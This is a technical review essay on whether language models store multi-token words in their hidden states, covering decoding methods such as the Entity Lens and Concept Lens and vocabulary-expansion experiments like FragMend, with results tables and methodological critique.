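Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing the token embedding of X with the hidden state at a word's last token. For "Calgary", this would be the state at `ary`, and the model would have to write `_Cal`, `g` and `ary`. As in their tests on artificially split words, they took the hidden state from a run that included the preceding Wikipedia text.

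In Llama-2-7b, the success rate rose steeply from about layer 3 or 4. The model repeated 64% of the words when given states from layers 5–7, and the rate declined in later layers. It repeated 77.4% of the words from the state of at least one layer.

The peak comes before probe accuracy stops falling at around layer 10, so for many words the whole word is available while some information about its tokens is still readable. The decline after layer 7 may occur because states from later layers are less suitable as input to the first layer, so it doesn't show that the model has lost the word.

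Success at layer 5 also doesn't prove that the word was complete at layer 5. The inserted state passes through all the layers again, and the early MLPs could finish building the word during this second pass. But neither `_Cal` nor `g` is in the new prompt, so attention can't collect anything more from them, and the state must already contain enough to identify the word.

### Training the prompt

The earlier *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single hidden state in GPT-J can be used to predict the model's output two or more positions later. At some layers, accuracy exceeded 48%. Applied at `_Cal`, the method would test whether `ary` can already be predicted from the hidden state. As with a logit lens at `g`, the prediction could succeed simply because the sequence is common.

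The Entity Lens recovers a name from the state at its last token. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) introduced it in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They replaced the handwritten prompt with a trained vector $\theta_\ell$ for each layer, which they call a task vector. The model receives only the hidden state $z^{(\ell)}$ and this vector, and training adjusts the vector to make the tokens of the correct name, $t_1, t_2, \dots$, as probable as possible:

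$$\theta_\ell = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{\text{names}} \sum_{k} \log P\big(t_k \mid z^{(\ell)}, \theta, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}\big)$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model with about 2.5 billion parameters, the task vector has only 2,560 entries, so it has little room to memorise names.

Morand and colleagues trained and tested the vectors on news text in which people had marked the names. With states from the middle layers, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3 reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Phi-2 reached 93% when it also had the original sentence, but it could then copy the name from it.

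As a control, they trained new task vectors on three-token sequences taken at random from the same text. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these, and at most 19% even when it could copy from the sentence. If the last hidden state simply contained a readable list of recent tokens, Phi-2 should have reproduced the random sequences about as easily as names.

Success depended more on how often a name occurs in the Pile than on how many tokens it has. Morand and colleagues conclude that models store frequent names in full at the last token, but not rarer ones, which they can copy from the text when needed. The group also trained vectors, starting from random noise, that could make the model write almost any name of reasonable length, so a lack of room in the hidden state doesn't explain the difference.

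### Does a failure mean that the word is missing?

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words that Llama-2-7b never repeated may be missing from its inner lexicon, but the prompt could also be at fault. Morand and colleagues applied two trained task vectors to the same kind of hidden state, taken from layer 20 of Phi-2. The one trained to recover names from these states recovered 64% of names, the one trained to copy names from a sentence recovered 41%, and a random vector recovered none. Recovery therefore depends on the prompt as well as the hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues wrote their prompt by hand, so a better one might recover many of the missing words.

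Exact matching also counts partial successes as failures. With the Entity Lens, Phi-2 wrote "Yangon" instead of "Rangoon", an older name for the same city, so the state had apparently kept the meaning but not the spelling. For "IGLS", the model wrote "GLIS", with the right letters in the wrong order. For "Roberto Mancini", it wrote "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian football manager. These errors suggest different things about what the model stores.

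The success rate also depends on the kind of text. In a later experiment, Kaplan and colleagues used a prompt that consisted of the inserted state repeated four times:

| Source of the words | Minimum occurrences in the test text | Words repeated |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 1 | 72.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 5 | 58.3% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 50 | 16.0% |

They suggest that Llama-2-7b hasn't stored many Arabic words. This is plausible because most of its training text was English. But Arabic words also tend to take more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake when it writes them out. One could ask the model to translate the word instead of repeating it. A correct translation would show that the state identifies the word even if the model can't spell it.

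### Does a success mean that the state contains the word?

A model may also write the right phrase by guessing. In Phi-2, Morand and colleagues recovered 33% of names from the embedding of the last token alone, which contains nothing about the preceding tokens. Some of these names were single tokens and needed no guessing, but such names make up only 13% of the test set under Pythia's tokenizer, so the model must have guessed many longer names from their last token. The rise from 33% to 64% in the middle layers is therefore better evidence than the 64% alone that the state represents the whole name.

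Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Faithful-Patchscopes*. They gave a model a sentence about purple broccoli, then inserted the hidden states for "broccoli" into a question asking whether it was green or purple. Models often answered "green", the usual colour. They tested four models on objects for which the models had a strong colour preference and others for which they had none. On average, a strong preference lowered the share of answers that matched the sentence by 18.84%.

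For objects strongly associated with one colour, Llama-3-8b named the colour given in the sentence only 23.4% of the time, even though the question offered just two colours. However, the test assumes that the state at "broccoli" contains the colour. If that information is only in the state at "purple", a wrong answer isn't a decoding error.

Their correction asks the same question again with the ordinary word in place of the inserted state, which reveals the model's usual preference, and subtracts part of that preference:

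$$\text{corrected score} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{inserted}} - \alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

This raised Llama-3-8b's rate on colours to 56.4%, but the improvement doesn't prove that the state contained "purple". Suppose "green" scores 3 points higher than "purple" with the ordinary word, but only 1 point higher with an inserted state that has no colour information. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected difference is $2 \times 1 - 3 = -1$, so "purple" still wins. A useful control would be to insert "broccoli" from a sentence that mentions no colour and check how often the corrected method still returns "purple".

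Gong, Yang and colleagues tested attributes such as colour and gender rather than the repetition of words, but a similar bias could affect unusual phrases. Given the state at the end of "a slice of cake", a model might write "a piece of cake" because the idiom is more familiar. Decoding would then make the altered phrase, "a slice of cake", look like a stored one.

### Candidate lists and trained decoders

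Researchers can also score a list of possible phrases against the hidden state, using a vector for each phrase, instead of having the model write a phrase. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who developed the J-lens, did this with their Template Lens. Gong, Huang and Wang (not the *Faithful-Patchscopes* group) rebuilt it to compare with their own method. For each phrase, they generated 200 sentence openings that the phrase would naturally complete and averaged the model's hidden states at the ends of these openings. They then subtracted the average across all phrases and corrected for directions in which hidden states generally vary.

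The Template Lens can find only phrases on its list. The original list had 12,800 entries. The rebuilt one had 38,400, but contained only 25.7% of the phrases in the group's main test.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also developed the Oracle Lens, which needs no fixed list because it trains extra models to turn a hidden state into a phrase and back. This takes far more computation. Gong, Huang and Wang estimate 2,000–4,000 hours on an A100 graphics card for one layer, compared with 20–30 hours for the Template Lens plus the computation needed to generate its sentence openings.

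### The Concept Lens

Gong, Huang and Wang designed the Concept Lens to avoid the fixed list and the compute-intensive training. In their main example, Llama-3.1-8B is prompted to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model presumably has to represent "black hole" first, although that phrase isn't in the prompt.

The Concept Lens first proposes candidate phrases. At layer 24, the J-lens ranks `black` eighth among all tokens. The Concept Lens takes this and other tokens from the ranking as possible first tokens, gives each one to the model with the original prompt, and lets the model complete the phrase. Here, the candidates might include "black hole" and "black coffee".

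It then derives a vector for each candidate $C$. A fixed prompt tells the model to keep the candidate in mind and continues with a sentence about the capital of France. The method reads the hidden states in that unrelated sentence, subtracts the usual state at each position, and takes a weighted average:

$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t \big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the state at position $t$ after the model receives the candidate, $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, and the weights $\alpha_t$ sum to 1. The researchers chose the weights using 300 single-token words, whose J-lens directions are known. The sentence about France is the same for every candidate, so differences between the vectors should come from the candidates. If the vector comes from a different layer than the state under study, the researchers search for a vector at the state's layer that has the same effect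 under the J-lens.

Finally, it scores each candidate by how closely its vector matches the original hidden state $h$ after both have passed through the J-lens:

$$\text{score}(C) \propto \left\langle \frac{N(J_\ell v_C)}{\lVert N(J_\ell v_C)\rVert},\; N(J_\ell h) \right\rangle$$

$N$ is the model's final rescaling step, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. Single tokens get scores on the same scale, so we can rank "black hole" against every token in the model's vocabulary as well as against other phrases. The R-lens can replace the J-lens in this procedure.

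Gong, Huang and Wang tested the derived vectors in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using the same 500 split words as in their test of the pieces' own J-lens directions. The vector derived from two pieces, such as `air` and `port`, was closest to the direction of the intact word in 98.0–99.8% of cases, depending on the model. The average of the pieces' own directions was closest to it in at most 67% of cases.

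This result extends the evidence for detokenization to much larger models and shows that information about the whole word persists into later, unrelated text. But the researchers supplied the word's spelling and only 500 possible answers, so they tested deriving the vector, not searching for an unknown phrase.

### Finding phrases that the text never mentions

The main test used 2,400 prompts like the one about the black hole. A success meant that the unspoken phrase ranked among the top ten entries at any layer in a broad middle range. The results are averages over the five models:

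| Method | Phrase among the candidates | Phrase in the top ten | Top ten when supplied as a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Most failures happened because the right phrase wasn't on the list of candidates. When the researchers added it, the Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten in 80.2–98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the underlying lens. Random rankings did so less than 0.4% of the time, so the high rates aren't explained by the extra chances that come from checking many layers.

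The model's own associations could affect the candidates here too, because the model receives the original prompt and can solve the riddle again. Llama-3.3-70B proposed the right phrase for 75.5% of prompts with the R-lens and 70.6% without any clue from the lens. Qwen3.6-27B did better without the lens (61.7%) than with it (43.0%). A candidate list that includes the right phrase is therefore weak evidence about the hidden state.

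Swapping hidden states provides better evidence. Gong, Huang and Wang paired prompts about the same property of two different things. They kept the candidates and their vectors fixed but scored them against the hidden state from the partner prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of phrases in the top ten fell from 71.1% to 0.7%, and it also fell sharply in the other models. The ranking therefore depends on the hidden state. The Llama test used layer 27 of 32, much later than the layers where models combine the tokens of a word.

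To test whether changing the phrase changes the answer, the researchers also removed one phrase's direction from the hidden states and added its partner's. The partner's answer entered the model's top ten in 27.6–60.9% of trials, depending on the model and lens, and in 15.7–59.4% of trials the original answer also dropped out. Both changes occurred in only 1.4–9.8% of trials with the Template Lens's directions and in at most 1.6% with random directions.

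These interventions are good evidence that the derived directions influence the model's answers, but weaker evidence that the model normally represents the phrase before it answers. Adding a direction for "black hole" might make "event horizon" more likely simply because the two are associated. The group also warns that a model may solve some prompts without representing the expected phrase.

### Naming a phrase and finding its boundaries

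None of these experiments required finding phrase boundaries in ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues knew where each word ended, Morand and colleagues used names that people had marked, and the Concept Lens was tested on phrases that don't appear in the text.

Morand and colleagues also applied the Entity Lens to every token of "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At "Lights", one middle layer of Phi-2 gave "Paris, the City of Light", and at "landmark", the last layer gave "Eiffel Tower". The erasure score could not have shown either connection. But the embedding of "The", which contains only the token itself, gave "U.S. News & World Report". A task vector trained only on names makes the model write a name even when there is none, so its output doesn't show which tokens belong together.

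The erasure score can mark "Michael Jordan" as a unit in running text without a list of candidates, but it can't show whether the model represents the basketball player or the computer scientist.

One could also use decoding to find boundaries, by running the repetition test at every position and keeping an output only if it matches the text that ends there. At `ary`, the output "Calgary" would match the last three tokens and mark them as a segment. This method would need no probes or candidate list, but it would take a separate run for every position and layer. To account for guessing, one could discard phrases that the model can already write from the last token's embedding.

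The repetition test can also help evaluate the erasure lists. By Kaplan and colleagues' measure, Llama-3-8B could repeat a larger share of multi-token words than Llama-2-7b. This is further evidence that Llama-3-8B's erasure lists contain so few words because the method misses words the model has stored. In Llama-2-7b, researchers could compare the erasure scores of the words the model repeats with those of the 22.6% it never repeats. If the two groups had similar scores, the erasure score would probably measure something other than whether the model has stored a word.

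## Can the recovered words be used as new tokens?

If the hidden state at `ary` represents Calgary, researchers should be able to turn it into a new token, so that the tokenizer produces one token for "Calgary" instead of three. Adding tokens to a trained model, known as vocabulary expansion, mainly saves computation, but it also tests the idea of an implicit vocabulary. This test is harder than the repetition test, in which the model only has to write the word again, because the model must continue sensibly after the new token in ordinary text and predict it in the right places.

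### From a hidden state to a token

A new token needs an input embedding and a row in the output matrix. Kaplan and colleagues derived both from hidden states in Llama-2-7b. For each word, they found the earliest layer $\ell$ from which the model could repeat it and kept the hidden state from that layer. They left out words that the model never repeated.

A state from layer 5 isn't in the form that the first layer expects, so they had to convert it. They ran every existing token through the model by itself, recorded its hidden state after each layer, and looked for the matrix that best turns these states back into the tokens' embeddings:

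$$T_{\ell,E} = \arg\min_{T} \sum_{t} \lVert T\,h_\ell(t) - e_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } T^\top T = I$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is its embedding. The condition on the right lets the matrix rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. A second matrix, $T_{\ell,U}$, converts states into rows of the output matrix in the same way.

The new words are not used to fit these matrices. If the fitted matrices still work for "Calgary", the state at `ary` must resemble the state the model would have computed if "Calgary" had always been a token.

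The last step is a short training run. If $\hat{e}$ is the converted embedding, the final one is

$$e = \hat{e} + W_E\,\hat{e}$$

and a matrix $W_U$ adjusts the output row similarly. Both matrices start at zero and apply to all new words alike. Kaplan and colleagues trained them on 20 million tokens, which took up to 30 minutes on one graphics card. They call the method "finetuning-free" because the model's own weights stay frozen.

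### How well the new tokens worked

They compared the expanded model with the unchanged one and with a baseline in which each new word's embedding starts as the average of its pieces' embeddings. They measured how often each model's top prediction for the next token was right.

| | English Wikipedia | Biomedical abstracts | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words tried | 14,100 | 9,500 | 4,400 |
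| Words added | 10,100 | 5,400 | 700 |
| Reduction in tokens | 10.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| **All words** | | | |
| Unchanged model | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Vectors from hidden states | 51.9% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| Averaged embeddings | 47.3% | 47.9% | 21.1% |
| **Added words, new token predicted** | | | |
| Vectors from hidden states | 17.1% | 18.0% | 40.2% |
| Averaged embeddings | 7.1% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
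| **Added words, new token or old first token predicted** | | | |
| Unchanged model | 32.2% | 28.0% | 41.3% |
| Vectors from hidden states | 28.4% | 25.9% | 41.4% |
| Averaged embeddings | 17.8% | 17.1% | 11.9% |

With vectors from hidden states, overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. (The paper's introduction says performance on English Wikipedia improved slightly, but the table shows a slight fall.) Averaged embeddings reduced accuracy much more, especially in Arabic. A badly placed output row can cause errors throughout a text, because it competes with every other token at every position.

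The new tokens worked less well as predictions in English. When an added word came next, the model predicted its new token 17.1% of the time, and another 11.3% of the time it started to spell the word out by predicting the first of its old pieces. In Arabic, it nearly always used the new token. The unchanged model has an easier task because it only has to predict `_Cal`, while the expanded model has to predict the whole of "Calgary" when it uses the new token.

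The training step may have contributed more to the Arabic result than to the English one. A matrix that acts on vectors with 4,096 entries can't move all 10,100 English vectors independently, but it could in principle do so for the 700 Arabic ones. Training alone wasn't enough, though, since the averaged embeddings went through the same step and did far worse.

The new tokens would probably save somewhat less on other text, because Kaplan and colleagues took their candidate words from the test text.

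### Choosing words by decoding or by frequency

Shorter inputs matter most in languages that tokenizers handle badly. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found that the tokenizer of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B needs almost ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia as for the same text in English, although the two versions have similar numbers of characters. They expanded the vocabularies of this model and two smaller ones, one language at a time. Seven of their 14 languages use the Latin script (English, Hungarian, Vietnamese, Scottish Gaelic, Māori, Tok Pisin and Southern Sotho) and seven use other scripts (Persian, Hindi, Serbian, Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese).

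The usual way to choose new tokens is to continue byte-pair encoding on text in the target language, which adds the most frequent combinations. Mehta and colleagues compared this with adding the words that the model could repeat. In five languages with very fragmented text, the repeatable words gave a better balance between tokens saved and accuracy kept. They did so even when both sets of tokens started from averaged embeddings, so the advantage came partly from the choice of words. With more text to choose from, byte-pair encoding saved more tokens, but accuracy fell by up to 60 points on a topic classification test in Odia.

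This result is the most relevant to an implicit vocabulary because it suggests that words a model can repeat also make better tokens. However, byte-pair encoding often adds fragments, while the list of repeatable words contains only whole words, so the advantage could come from using whole words, whether or not the model can repeat them. Adding tokens for equally frequent words that failed the repetition test would distinguish the two explanations.

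Another experiment compared different starting vectors for the same list of words. After training that adjusted only the new tokens' vectors, those derived from hidden states did best in most languages with non-Latin scripts, in several cases by about 20 points. In Latin-script languages, averaged embeddings did best, perhaps because the pieces of those words are longer and more informative. Hidden states also worked poorly for languages that the model doesn't officially support.

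### Adding fragments of words

Kaplan and colleagues' method can add only complete words that occur in the available text. This limits the savings when there is little text, and many of the words are too rare to save much. In a Burmese sample of 1,000 sequences, only 193 candidate words occurred at least five times.

Mehta and colleagues therefore looked for word fragments that the model forms by merging tokens before it forms the whole word. The tokenizer they studied splits "Layla" into `L`, `ay` and `la`. The model could write "Lay" from the state at `ay` in the first layer, and "Layla" from the state at `la` in the fifth. They call this subword detokenization, and their method, FragMend, uses both these fragments and whole words.

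FragMend tests every run of adjacent tokens within a word. A fragment can pass the test in several words, which gives it several possible vectors. FragMend uses the vector from a place where the fragment is a complete word, if there is one, and otherwise uses the one from the earliest successful layer.

The fragments are weaker evidence of stored units than the whole words are. As Mehta and colleagues describe the test, the model's output only has to begin with the fragment. For example, the model could output "Layer" from the state at `ay`, and the fragment "Lay" would still pass.

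Fragments can also make tokenization worse, because common software applies added tokens before the tokenizer's own merges. If "development" normally becomes `deve`, `lop` and `ment`, adding `elop` can turn it into `de`, `v`, `elop` and `ment`. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) describes the same problem, in which adding "stand" would break up the existing token "standard". FragMend leaves out items shorter than three characters, and this rule raised scores on a reading comprehension test by up to 15 points.

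With 1,000 training sequences, FragMend added two to three times as many items as the whole-word method and saved up to three times as many tokens, as in Burmese. The scores below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Language | Reading: original | Reading: whole words | Reading: FragMend | Topics: original | Topics: whole words | Topics: FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 87.7 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
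| Hindi | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 81.5 |
| Serbian | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 85.2 |
| Amharic | 53.7 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Gujarati | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| Odia | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Burmese | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

Mehta and colleagues describe the losses in Odia and Burmese as minor compared with the whole-word method. That is fair for topic classification, where a few recognisable words may be enough, but in reading comprehension FragMend scored 10 points lower than whole words in Odia and 11 lower in Burmese. Whole words also caused larger losses here than in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, including almost 10 points in Persian. Next-word accuracy may therefore not reflect damage that appears when a model has to answer questions about a passage.

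As in Kaplan and colleagues' English results, the model often wrote words with their old tokens instead of the new ones. In Hindi, FragMend's tokens could have shortened the model's own output by 37.6%, but the actual reduction was about 12%. Generation was 3 to 15% faster, depending on the language.

A comparison of four Qwen3.5 models shows how much the choice of words depends on the repetition test. Larger models generally saved more tokens, but the 4-billion-parameter model saved fewer than the trend predicted. When Mehta and colleagues read its outputs for 40 Gujarati words, they found reasoning text or invented instructions at some layer for nearly half of them. The 2-billion-parameter model never produced either. The 4-billion-parameter model may know just as many words but be worse at following the prompt.

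### What does a working token prove?

Expansion replaces a split word's pieces with one new token, so positions after "Calgary" can no longer attend to `_Cal` or `g`. Llama-2-7b's accuracy hardly changed, so one vector can supply most of what the model needs from a split word to predict ordinary text. This supports the idea that later layers could work from the whole word alone.

A model's ability to use a recovered word as a single token doesn't show that it normally ignores the word's pieces. When the tokenizer splits "Calgary", the states at `_Cal` and `g` are still available, and later layers may use them. Average accuracy also barely reflects performance on tasks that depend on the pieces, such as spelling a word or copying an unusual string exactly.

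A working token is also possible without any evidence that the model treats the sequence as a unit. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, trained an input embedding for each new token directly. They ran a model on short texts with the original pieces, then adjusted the new embedding $e$ until the hidden states after it were as similar as possible:

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}} \left[ \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \big\lVert h_i^{\text{new}}(e) - h_j^{\text{original}} \big\rVert^2 \right]$$

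Each pair in $M$ matches a later token's position in the shortened text, $i$, with its position in the original text, $j$.

One experiment added 5,000 French tokens to the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chosen to shorten text as much as possible, whether or not they were whole words. The model then used 21% fewer tokens and scored 72.2% on French multiple-choice tests, compared with 72.1% before. Nobody had checked whether the model already combined the sequences that the new tokens replaced.

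The method also partly worked for names and phrases such as "spill the beans". Eight models given the new tokens produced correct definitions 64.6% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% for the original pieces and 6.7% for averaged embeddings. The low score for averaged embeddings is further evidence that the meaning of such phrases isn't in their token embeddings. The training can recover that meaning from the model's layers, but this doesn't show whether the model combines a phrase early into one vector or spreads its meaning across several positions, since the training could work in either case.

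Kaplan and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that the model stores words, because their vectors come from hidden states the model already computes and are converted using only existing tokens. Their later training makes the evidence less direct. Mehta and colleagues' evidence is even less direct because their training adjusts each new vector separately.

### Could erasure scores choose the new tokens?

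As of October 2026, no published work appears to use erasure scores to choose new tokens. Kaplan et al. and Mehta et al. both used the repetition test, so their success doesn't show that choosing words by erasure score would have given the same ones.

The published erasure lists would make poor token lists without filtering. A wrong boundary matters more in a tokenizer than in a list for human readers. If "enn State" became a token, it could take priority over the normal pieces of "Penn State" and leave a stray "P". In one of Feucht and colleagues' lists for the Pile, "hydroxyl" and "Respondent" could be useful tokens, but "-2-2007-061" would probably be useful in only a few documents.

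Erasure scores can find items that cross spaces, such as "North Dakota", which both expansion methods exclude because they first divide text into words. Mehta and colleagues suggest such longer items as a next step, and their experiment could be adapted to test the erasure score. Researchers could draw three lists of equal length from the same text, one chosen by erasure score, one by the repetition test and one by frequency, and give all the new tokens vectors in the same way. If the model stayed more accurate with the high-scoring sequences than with the frequent ones, for the same reduction in token count, the erasure score would be identifying something the model can use.
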